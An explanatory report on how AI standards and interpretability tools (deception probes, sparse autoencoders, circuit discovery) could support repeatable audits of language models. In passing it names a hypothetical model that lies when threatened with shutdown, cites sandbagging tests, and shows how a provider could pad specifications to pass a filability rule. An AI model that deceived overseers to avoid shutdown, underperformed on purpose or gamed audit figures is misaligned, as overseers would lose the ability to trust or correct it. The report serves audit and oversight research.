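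The voting and comment period on the committee draft closed on 15 August 2023, according to ISO/IEC. In *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues (2023) described how the draft sorted existing methods. They also relayed a criticism from a study for the European Commission that the draft didn't compare how mature the methods were or discuss known limitations, such as whether a method reflects the system's actual decision process.

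An auditor would need that comparison, because a catalogue without it doesn't distinguish reliable methods from unreliable ones. The final version has an annex on concerns and limitations, which may partly answer the criticism. In the March 2025 draft, though, that annex's headings are mostly about people and presentation. They cover cognitive biases, persuasion, security and privacy, ease of use and information overload, but not whether a method's output is true.

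Tracked changes in the March draft show that ISO/IEC added "and interpretability" to a title that had mentioned only explainability. In the early statement of purpose on the AI Standards Hub's page, the overarching goal of explainability was to "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems, but in the published introduction it is to "evaluate" that trustworthiness. The new stated purpose is closer to an auditor's work.

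ISO/IEC completed TS 6254 on 5 September 2025, about ten months after its target date of 11 November 2024. The deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which several later studies built on, also came out in 2025, so the committee had little chance to consider it.

BSI, the UK's national standards body, announced the publication of TS 6254 in *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), but the announcement describes the specification's coverage poorly. It presents the document as a way to build transparency into AI systems, while ISO/IEC states that its concept of explainability doesn't include transparency. It also mentions AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit, as an example of the value of explainable AI, although fairness frameworks are outside the specification's scope. In the United States, INCITS (2026) adopted the specification unchanged as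 a national document.

### TS 6254 against the six tests

TS 6254 partly passes the coverage test. Its definition of explainability allows for analysis with outside tools, and a probe or sparse autoencoder latent can supply a rationale if a causal test supports it. It is still unclear whether the catalogue names probes or sparse autoencoders.

The public text doesn't specify a model version, training examples, layer, token rule, dictionary width or firing threshold for a run, or give rules for choosing them. It also has no control runs with expected results, no error rates or pass mark, and no requirement for a second analyst to repeat the work. The clauses outside the public text may address some of these points, most likely in the two pages on evaluation. Given the stated scope, an auditor should expect guidance there rather than requirements.

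The parties to an audit can still make the definitions binding by contract. If the contract requires "an explanation, as defined in TS 6254", the developer can supply a justification that has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The developer has to identify a cause if the contract instead requires "a rationale, as defined in TS 6254", and a probe score alone won't be enough.

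## Do other published standards go further?

ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for measuring the performance of classifiers, goes further than TS 6254. Because a probe is a classifier, an auditor can already hold an analyst to TS 4213's requirements on test data and tuning. Published standards on transparency, explainability and car safety are less useful because they mostly don't prescribe a method.

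### Transparency and explainability

IEEE, an international association of engineers, approved IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in December 2021. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, and IEEE had issued no amendments by June 2026. It covers robots, chatbots and other systems that use machine learning. IEEE defines testable levels of transparency and sets requirements that a system "shall" meet to reach each level, so an assessor can find that a system fails to meet them.

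*IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by members of the working group, describes the draft. It has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The assessor checks whether the property required at each level is present. For accident investigators, the draft levels for robots were roughly:

| Level | What investigators get |
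|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A dated log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log |

Level 4 comes closest to probes and sparse autoencoders, because recording reasons requires access to internal processes that a public interface doesn't normally expose. A chatbot's developer could log probe scores, active latents or the model's own written reasoning. The draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action, which is stricter than TS 6254's definition of an explanation. But an assessor who only checks that the log contains reasons won't find out whether those reasons caused the action.

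The levels for safety certifiers are more helpful for repeating a test. At the higher levels, certifiers may need the source code, details of the training data, and everything else required to reproduce the developer's checks. If a developer's safety case relied on a deception probe, that material should include the probe's weights, threshold and test transcripts. A second analyst could then repeat the test, although the developer would still have chosen all the settings.

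A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group. For users, level 1 means providing a manual. *IEEE P7001* therefore warns that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading. It also acknowledges that some higher levels depend on techniques that researchers have not yet developed. IEEE intends 7001 as an "umbrella" for narrower standards, and a standard for language models could contain rules for probes. The working group's page lists no active projects.

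According to IEEE (2024), its separate guide to explainable AI, IEEE 2894-2024, defines the subject, matches types of method to situations, and covers how to evaluate performance. In an earlier abstract, *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, IEEE promised "measurable solutions" for evaluating accuracy, privacy and security. An analyst might find a useful metric in the guide, but using it would be voluntary.

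A third IEEE document, the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (P2976), could eventually matter more. IEEE approved the project in November 2025, and the standard is still unfinished. It would set mandatory requirements for calling a method or system explainable, and distinguish partly explainable systems from fully explainable ones. If the working group counted a probe as an explainable "method", it would have to decide what evidence the probe needs.

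The German standards body DIN takes a looser approach in DIN SPEC 92001-3, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a general guide to explainability throughout a model's life cycle. DIN still listed it as current in June 2026, and says it isn't a requirements specification but can be a basis for writing specific requirements. An auditor therefore couldn't enforce it as it stands, but a committee drafting rules for probes could borrow its concepts.

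ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published two documents titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing*. The first, a 2023 group report, covers the steps that designers and implementers of AI platforms should take. Its scope includes post hoc analysis, so a probe could fit, although the report is meant for people who build systems rather than audit them. The second, TS 104 224, is a Technical Specification issued in March 2025. ETSI's Technical Specifications can contain requirements, so a company that has agreed to follow this one should check each clause instead of relying on the report.

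ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. It could help two laboratories describe a model in the same terms, but it doesn't specify how to get a result from the activations.

Definitions of explainability are still changing. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, found no universally applicable definition of explainable systems or guide to developing them. They propose including the correctness of explanations in the definition, which TS 6254 doesn't do. Their definition also allows one system to explain another, which would cover a probe if its score counted as an explanation. These proposals are for future standards and don't include settings for any particular tool.

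### Safety standards for self-driving cars

Car safety standards approach explanation from another direction. An engineer has to show why a hazard could occur, and an explanation method is useful only if it can supply that evidence. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, examined what four publications demand:

- **AMLAS** (2021), guidance from the University of York on safety cases for machine learning.
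- **ISO 21448** (2022), on hazards that arise even when a car's systems work as designed.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** (2024), on AI in road vehicles.
- **ISO 26262** (2018), on hazards from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems.

Priyadershi and colleagues looked for clauses that explicitly or implicitly require explanatory evidence. They assigned each clause to a stage of the safety life cycle and labelled its demand "Hard", "Soft" or "Gap". These labels seem to mean an explicit demand, a weaker one and a missing one, but the paper doesn't define them or report how many clauses received each, so another team couldn't check the coding.

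Priyadershi and colleagues turned the clauses into 19 criteria across seven stages, from hazard identification to incident investigation. They then asked whether each of six explanation methods produces the right type of output for each criterion, regardless of how well it performs.

ISO/PAS 8800, for example, describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, the AI component makes an error, and the error can spread through the system. The corresponding criterion requires a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its input features, doesn't meet this criterion because it produces only a ranked list. The list might put "brightness" first, but however accurate it is, it doesn't contain a path from brightness to a crash.

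A method scores 2 for satisfying a criterion, 1 for partly satisfying it and 0 for failing. At each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues compared the best causal method with the best non-causal one:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / (2 × number of criteria)

Hazard identification has four criteria and a maximum score of 8. Structural causal models, which represent causes and effects as a graph of arrows, score 8, and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3. The gap is 5/8, or 62.5%. Incident investigation and data management both have gaps of 50%. Priyadershi and colleagues treat a causal method as necessary when the gap is at least 30%, and only these three stages meet that threshold. At the other four stages, including runtime monitoring, a non-causal method does at least as well.

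They didn't score a probe, but their criteria are easy to apply to one. Runtime monitoring needs a signal that the system can compute while running, that can detect anomalies, and that provides a continuously updated indicator of safety. A probe that scores every answer arguably meets all three requirements. It would fail the path criterion for hazard identification, because it outputs only a number between 0 and 1, which doesn't show a path.

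Suppose the hazard is that a model lies when a user threatens to switch it off. In this case, the threat triggers an internal state that leads to the false answer, and the probe measures only the state. A causal test like the one in the discussion of TS 6254 would test whether the state leads to the false answer. To test whether the threat triggers the state, the analyst could remove the threat from the prompt and check whether the state disappears. Together, the two experiments would produce the right type of evidence for a safety case.

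One of the six methods is called "causal tracing". In language-model research, that name usually refers to restoring activations to find out which ones matter. Priyadershi and colleagues instead cite a textbook on causal inference for their method, so its scores don't necessarily apply to the language-model technique.

Even if a method produces the right type of output, such as a causal graph, an auditor would still have to test whether the graph's arrows are correct. Priyadershi and colleagues tested three methods on 1,996 driving clips, with seven kinds of disturbance such as fog and darkness. At the strictest setting, their fitted causal model found an effect for only three of the seven. A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven. Attempts to identify the root cause from later signals were right 30.4% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the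 most common cause (30.8%).

The 19 criteria also depend on a strict reading of the standards. When a clause requires causal analysis, Priyadershi and colleagues take it to mean evidence from interventions, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. The four researchers all work for NVIDIA and scored the methods themselves, although they plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring. Their broader point, that an auditor should decide what type of evidence a claim needs before asking how accurate a tool is, still seems right.

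Annex D is the part of ISO/PAS 8800 that deals most directly with explanation. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, it makes AI explainability a safety-related property. This gives a car maker a reason to consider explainability in its safety case, but doesn't help it choose a layer or threshold. Priyadershi and colleagues observe that safety standards generally describe outcomes without prescribing methods.

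### Scoring a probe under TS 4213

SC 42's rules for measuring classifiers are more specific. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (TS 4213, 2022) was still current but under review in September 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2023) adopted its text and title unchanged. TS 4213 defines a classifier as a trained model, with its associated mechanism, used to sort items into classes. A deception probe with a threshold fits this definition because it sorts answers into "lie" and "honest".

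Several requirements marked by "shall" would apply to a probe:

- The test and validation data contain no samples that overlap with the training data.
- The analyst uses the same test data for every model in a comparison.
- The analyst uses no information from the test data when adjusting hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns.
- Nobody modifies the evaluation environment during the assessment.
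- Any claim about performance takes account of the number and distribution of test samples.

The rule on hyperparameters is the most useful for an audit. It requires the analyst to choose a probe using separate validation data and then measure the chosen probe on the test data. An analyst who trains all 360 probes from the earlier example and keeps the one that does best on the test data breaks this rule. The rule on the environment also helps if the auditor counts the language model as part of the environment, because the developer then couldn't update the model halfway through.

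TS 4213 also gives good advice on misleading data. In one example, a classifier that should distinguish native from non-native Spanish speakers learns to recognise individual voices instead. The remedy is to make sure that no speaker appears in both the training and the test data. For a lie detector, this would mean keeping all versions of an interview in the same set. In another example, all the cat pictures are high-resolution and all the dog pictures are low-resolution, so the classifier learns to distinguish resolutions. A probe that detects disobedience instead of lying has a similar flaw. The advice is only a recommendation, so an analyst could ignore it and still conform to TS 4213.

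The scoring itself starts from a confusion matrix, a table that compares the classifier's decisions with the true classes. Suppose an analyst tests a probe on 1,000 answers, of which 50 are lies. TS 4213 puts the true classes in the columns:

| | Actually a lie | Actually honest |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 true positives | 19 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 10 false negatives | 931 true negatives |

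Accuracy is the share of all answers that the probe classifies correctly, which is (40 + 931)/1,000 = 97.1%. A probe that never flags anything would still score 95%. TS 4213 warns against comparing models by accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 40/59 = 67.8%. Recall, the share of lies that the probe catches, is 40/50 = 80%.

Suppose the analyst raises the threshold, and the same probe now flags 25 lies and 2 honest answers. Two further measures combine precision p and recall r into one number:

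F_β = (1 + β²)pr / (β²p + r)

A β above 1 gives more weight to catching lies, and a β below 1 gives more weight to avoiding false alarms.

| Measure | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Precision | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| F with β = 2 | 77.2% | 55.1% |
| F with β = 0.5 | 69.9% | 79.1% |

The higher threshold gives better accuracy even though the probe then misses half the lies. The lower threshold scores better with β = 2 and the higher one with β = 0.5, so an analyst can follow every formula in TS 4213 and still choose the β that supports the threshold they prefer. Reporting AUROC instead wouldn't show which threshold is better, because it summarises all thresholds and is the same in both columns. TS 4213 also cautions that AUROC is poorly suited to unbalanced data, and lies will probably be rare in most interviews.

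TS 4213 doesn't specify whether one sample in this kind of audit is an answer or a whole interview. An audit procedure would have to say which, because a low false-alarm rate per answer can add up to a high rate per interview, as with the ten-step task described earlier.

Even the statistical methods in TS 4213 leave some room for disagreement. It describes ways to correct for testing several probes at once, since a useless probe can pass by luck. The formula it labels "Bonferroni correction" is usually called Holm's method by statisticians. With three tests and p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Holm's method finds all three results significant at the 5% level. The ordinary Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/3, so it finds only the first significant. Two analysts who both report a "Bonferroni correction" could therefore disagree about two of the three probes.

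The recommendations in the reporting clause include stating the source and size of the training and test data, how the analyst established the true labels, and the numbers of correct and incorrect results at "representative operating points". An operating point corresponds to a threshold, but the clause doesn't define which ones are representative. TS 4213 also recommends reporting hyperparameter values. None of these provisions sets a minimum recall, a maximum false-alarm rate or a rule for choosing the layer.

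TS 4213 fits sparse autoencoders less well because they reconstruct activations instead of sorting items into classes. An analyst can turn a single latent into a classifier by picking a firing threshold and treating activation above it as a prediction of deception. The analyst can then put the predictions in a confusion matrix and calculate recall. But the specification doesn't explain how to train the autoencoder or find the latent.

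ISO/IEC is preparing a replacement, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026). It registered the document as a draft International Standard in May 2026 and has sent it to national members for the enquiry stage. Because the draft includes regression, it would extend coverage to probes that predict a quantity. Reconstructing activations, as sparse autoencoders do, doesn't clearly match any of the four tasks in the title.

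### Robustness and record-keeping

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep performing when conditions change. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview and can't contain requirements because it is a Technical Report. Part 2 (2023) is an International Standard on formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of a sample of tests.

A linear probe gives a simple example of such a proof. If the activations move by a distance of at most ε, the probe's weighted sum changes by at most ε‖w‖. The toy probe from the introduction has ‖w‖ = √1.8, or about 1.34, and its total before the sigmoid is 1.0. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a total of 0, so the score stays above 0.5, and the alarm is provably stable, for any movement shorter than 1.0/1.34, or about 0.75.

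An auditor would want to know whether rewording an answer could stop the probe from flagging it. Proving that it couldn't would require a bound on how far rewording can move the activations, which means analysing every layer of the language model before the probe. The proof also wouldn't show that the probe detects lies.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify organisations against it. It requires documented information on matters such as AI policy, risk assessments and assessments of AI's impact on people. If a company used a probe to control a risk, these records might mention the probe. A certifier could object to missing records, but the standard doesn't specify which token rule to use.

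*CEDAR-42001* (2026) shows how an audit against this standard can become more repeatable. Its method breaks clauses 4 to 10 into small requirements and audit questions, then applies fixed rules to the coded answers. The same coded answers always lead to the same findings, although two auditors could still code the same evidence differently.

### The verdict on the six tests

For the car safety publications, the verdict relies on the demands that Priyadershi and colleagues extracted.

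| Test | Transparency and explainability documents | Car safety publications | SC 42 measurement standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the tool | Partly, through broad definitions | Partly, if the tool supplies the type of evidence needed | Yes for probes, and for latents used as classifiers |
| Fixes the materials | Partly: IEEE 7001 can require training-data details | No | Partly: TS 4213 requires separate test data |
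| Fixes the settings | No | No | No, but TS 4213 forbids tuning them on test data |
| Demands control runs | No | No, though causal evidence needs comparisons | No: TS 4213 only recommends baselines |
| Sets error rates and a pass mark | No | No | No: TS 4213 gives formulas without limits |
| Prescribes reporting and a repeat run | Partly: IEEE 7001 can require materials for reproducing tests | No repeat run | Partly: TS 4213 requires an account of the test samples, but no repeat run |

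An audit contract could combine the strongest provisions by requiring conformity with TS 4213 and access to the materials that IEEE 7001 reserves for its higher levels. The auditor could then reject a probe the analyst had tuned on the test data and ask a second laboratory to repeat the run. The parties would have to write their own rules for the layer, tokens, controls and pass mark.

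## Are these tools ready for a fixed procedure?

The parties to an audit could now write most of a test procedure for a linear probe, although researchers don't yet know how to choose training examples that work for every kind of lie. Sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery are less ready, because analysts who make different but defensible choices can reach different findings about the same model. A committee could make the analysts agree by prescribing one set of choices, but it would need some reason to think that those choices give the right answer.

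### How often would two analysts disagree?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers the system's general logic. A provider might use circuit discovery to write that part. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often a second analyst, using the same model and software but different defensible settings, would file a different statement.

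The model was GPT-2 small. Its task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Anna". The model's components have 32,491 connections between them, and a circuit is the subset of connections that supposedly produces the behaviour. Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
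|---|---|
| How to score the importance of a connection | 7 |
| How to disable a connection | 7 |
| Which altered prompts to use for comparison | 4 |
| Which metric to use for the circuit's performance | 4 |
| How well a circuit must score, which determines its size | 3 |
| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Which random seed to use for selecting prompts | 5 |

A specification is one combination of choices. Mahale registered the plan before the main run, so the results could not influence the choice of options. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit scored well enough to count. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which fixed code turned into a statement of its location (early, middle or late layers) and size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

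The most common statement, from 41.1% of these specifications, was that the behaviour is located in a distributed circuit in the early layers. Another 28.5% located it in a sparse circuit in the late layers. Both describe the same model doing the same task, so a regulator who received both filings would have to resolve the contradiction.

Mahale summarises the disagreement as a flip rate, the chance that two different specifications lead to different statements:

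F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of specifications, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of specifications that lead to each statement. Suppose that of ten specifications, five lead to statement A, three to B and two to C. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of specifications, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 agree. The other 62 disagree, so the flip rate is 62/90, or 69%.

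For the 7,561 real specifications, the flip rate was 73.2%. Because there were nine possible statements, the rate could not have gone much above 89%. When Mahale compared only specifications that used the same metric, it fell to 59.4%. Holding any other single choice fixed left it above 70%.

A committee could easily standardize the wrong choice. The method of disabling connections and the choice of altered prompts together accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. The metric accounted for only 0.7% of that variation, but it had the largest effect on the statements.

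Part of the disagreement arises because the circuits range from 10 to 10,000 connections. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, which reduced the average flip rate to 27.1%. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same statement, but for those with 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%, depending on size, when the statement included the size class.

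### Are the circuits better than random ones?

Mahale also drew random circuits of matching sizes and used the same code to turn them into statements. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones had a lower flip rate (27.5%) than the random ones (42.3%), so circuit discovery does find something real about the model. Over all sizes together, the random circuits had the lower rate (67.7%, against 73.2% for the discovered ones), but a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same statement. Even with discovered circuits, two analysts would still disagree too often for a filing.

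Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable. If different circuits were equally good descriptions of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Any two of Mahale's circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, which is little more than chance. Two circuits that are each right on an unrelated 70% of sentences would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.015.

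The study covers one small model and one task. It examines circuits, not probes or dictionaries, so 73.2% is not an error rate for a lie detector. Mahale doesn't predict whether the rate would be higher or lower in a larger model, which has more components. As of August 2026, Mahale had planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it. The software also lacks at least one defensible way of disabling connections, so Mahale did not test the full range of defensible choices.

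If a procedure fixed all seven choices, only one specification would be left, and every analyst would report the same answer. Whether that answer was "early layers" or "late layers" would depend on what the committee had picked. Mahale's results don't show which is correct.

### The filability rule

Mahale proposes a rule that avoids having to pick. The most common claim is "filable" at tolerance α if its share of the specifications is at least 1 − α. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, it needs 95%, 90% and 80%. The most common claim in the study had 41.1%, so it failed at all three. The simplest statement Mahale tried, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9% and also failed at all three.

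To apply the rule, a provider lists the defensible options for each choice, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns a result into a claim. It then runs the specifications and reports the most common claim's share, the flip rate and how many specifications produced nothing. The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right.

However, the share depends on which specifications are listed, so a provider can inflate it. If 120 of 200 specifications agree, the share is 60%. Adding 200 near-copies of the agreeing ones raises the share to 320 of 400, or 80%, which passes at the loosest tolerance. Requiring citations makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The balance can also shift by accident. One of the four metrics accounted for 52% of Mahale's surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, because specifications with the other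 metrics failed more often.

A vague claim also passes easily, since every specification would support "the model uses some of its layers". Even when 80% of specifications support a claim, about 32% of pairs of specifications disagree if the other 20% all support one rival claim. Mahale's own plan was to treat any flip rate above 20% as a sign of instability.

The rule could still be useful for probes. Suppose an auditor trains the 360 probes from the earlier example, and 306 of them (85%) flag an interview as deceptive. The auditor could file the finding at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%, and would learn much more from this than from one probe's score. But the probes could agree because they share a mistake, such as confusing disobedience with lying, as probes did in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, so the auditor would still need the controls.

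### Do dictionaries repeat?

The nearest equivalent to Mahale's experiment for sparse autoencoders is to train the same kind of dictionary several times with different random seeds. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. On that evidence, an auditor who reported on "the deception latent" might be describing something that a second laboratory's dictionary didn't contain.

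Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more detailed and somewhat more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). They called a latent "stable" if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and "unstable" if it recurred in at most 5%. In the main set-up, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest fell in between.

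The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Type | Average active latents | Variation in activations captured | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, an older design | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older design gives the most repeatable results but captures less of what is in the activations. Longer training didn't eliminate the instability in TopK, where the unstable share had levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

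The unstable latents seem to matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off stable latents, the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions worsened much more than when they switched off four times as many unstable ones. They used four times as many because unstable latents are active less often. The word "substring" also appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, which means many unstable latents respond to fragments of words rather than ideas.

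Unstable latents still carry some information. As a group, they cover nearly the same region of activation space in every dictionary, but each dictionary divides that region differently. A second analyst using a different dictionary could therefore find the same information without finding the same latent.

Based on these results, an audit procedure could require the analyst to train several dictionaries and make claims only about latents that recur in nearly all of them. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled recurring latents from several runs into new dictionaries. After brief further training, these captured about as much of the activations as ordinary dictionaries. But a 46-degree limit is loose. Two latents that far apart could be active on different passages, so an auditor should also check that matched latents are active on the same interviews.

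The study used a small, old model and dictionaries one-eighth the size of Paulo and Belrose's, so the difference between their 30% shared features and its 52% stable features doesn't show that the technology has improved.

### Would a random model pass?

Repeated training runs can produce the same dictionary, with sensible labels, even if an auditor can learn nothing true about the model from it. One way to check is to run the method on a model with random weights, as in the randomisation studies that NIST surveyed.

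Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that the usual scores for labels fail this test, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the check with a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Its latents could also get high label scores, but few of them recurred across seeds, whereas a large share of the trained model's latents did. Checking for recurrence therefore catches a failure that label scores miss, which is a good reason for a procedure to require it.

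Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. They started each dictionary direction at a random value and let training move it only slightly, to a cosine similarity of no less than 0.8 with its starting point. On a layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, the restricted dictionaries did about as well as normal ones:

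| Test | Restricted | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a latent's label where it is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text with a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the test behind the last result, researchers transfer latent values between cities, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language spoken there. Nearly random directions were good enough for this, so a causal check may not settle the matter.

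"Nearly random" overstates the point, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. The result can be 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts learned direction. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the fact-changing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training therefore contributes something, but the standard tests barely detect it, so a procedure that relied on them would pass poor dictionaries.

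Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders find the right features in artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

One of those three, BatchTopK, was as repeatable as TopK in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, so repeatability doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the autoencoders mostly recovered the most frequent directions. A particular kind of lie may be rare in the training text, so a dictionary could reconstruct activations well and still have no latent for it.

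### Can an auditor rely on the labels?

Before using a latent, an analyst has to decide whether its label is good enough. Usually, one language model writes the label and another tests it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the resulting scores depend on the set-up. It scored about 250 latents in each of two models, and varied the text, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels.

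They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that the same latents always score well, and a value near 0 means that the scores are mostly noise. The most stable of the four scoring methods asks a model to pick out the passages on which the latent is active:

| What changed | Reliability in Pythia-160M | Reliability in Apertus-8B |
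|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Scores can reasonably change with the type of text, because a latent for programming terms should do better on code than on encyclopedia articles. That doesn't explain changes between random draws from the same text. With this method and two of the others, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. The average score over all latents stayed fairly steady, so a report that gave only the average would not have shown the problem. Together, these choices also affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

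An audit procedure would have to fix the passages or average over many draws. With fixed passages, two analysts would get the same score, but that score might have been quite different with other passages. Averaging is the better rule, though it takes more work. Van der Ben and colleagues offer a stability check and a minimum reporting checklist, which a committee could adopt without choosing a type of autoencoder.

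Absorption needs a separate check. In the earlier example, the deception and insurance fraud latents could both recur across seeds and have accurate labels, but the deception latent would still miss false insurance claims in every dictionary. Only a test of recall on several kinds of known lies would reveal these misses.

### Is a plain probe better?

An auditor can train a probe directly on the activations to detect whether an answer is a lie, without using a sparse autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders transferred poorly to new tasks or performed badly in practical uses, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. Van der Ben and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders didn't consistently outperform simpler methods.

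An auditor with labelled examples of lies should therefore start with a plain probe, which also has far fewer settings to specify. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. An auditor might use one to find signs that a model represents, say, the likelihood of being caught, then collect examples and train a probe to check. The autoencoder's results don't need to be as repeatable in this case, because the evidence comes from the probe.

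### Do probe results repeat?

A finished probe gives very repeatable results on a fixed text. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes on three language models, varying the precision of the model's arithmetic and the number of texts processed together. Both slightly change how the activations are rounded. At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed. With 32-bit arithmetic throughout, changing the number of texts changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

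Verdicts on the model's own answers were less consistent because the answers changed. With a common 16-bit format, changing only the number of texts altered the model's wording by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the wording differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where it matched. An audit procedure can avoid nearly all of these changes in verdict by requiring both analysts to score the same saved transcripts instead of repeating the interviews.

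Khatri also warns against comparing runs by accuracy. If six verdicts change from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one case although eleven verdicts changed. In the experiment, the change in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. A second analyst should therefore compare verdicts one by one.

These probes classified film reviews and spam, not lies, and Khatri didn't retrain them with different seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each design of their probes for cyberattack requests with 100 seeds. Choosing the best seed on validation data typically lowered the probes' weighted error rate by only 0.003, while replacing a simple averaging probe with the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. The seed is therefore a minor problem for probes, though not for dictionaries. Natarajan and colleagues compared 2,000 probes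 and showed that the training examples are a much larger problem.

### Do probes work on new data?

A probe that gives repeatable results can still be consistently wrong about a kind of lie it hasn't seen. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading tests, but 0.61, not far above guessing, on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained on the same kinds of data as the tests scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

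The information was therefore present in the activations, but training on role-play had picked out the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars tried to correct this by asking a language model to describe 100 directions in the training data and rate how well each would carry over to other settings. A probe limited to the 19 best-rated directions reached 0.88 on the harder insider-trading test, but only 0.66 on sandbagging. The result is promising, but it comes from one model and one training set, and the probe would still miss a lot of sandbagging.

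*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes the same pattern in probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Probes could do well when trained and tested on the same kind of data, but they largely failed to separate correct from incorrect answers when the training data came from a different task. Long answers were the worst affected, which is a problem for audits based on long interviews.

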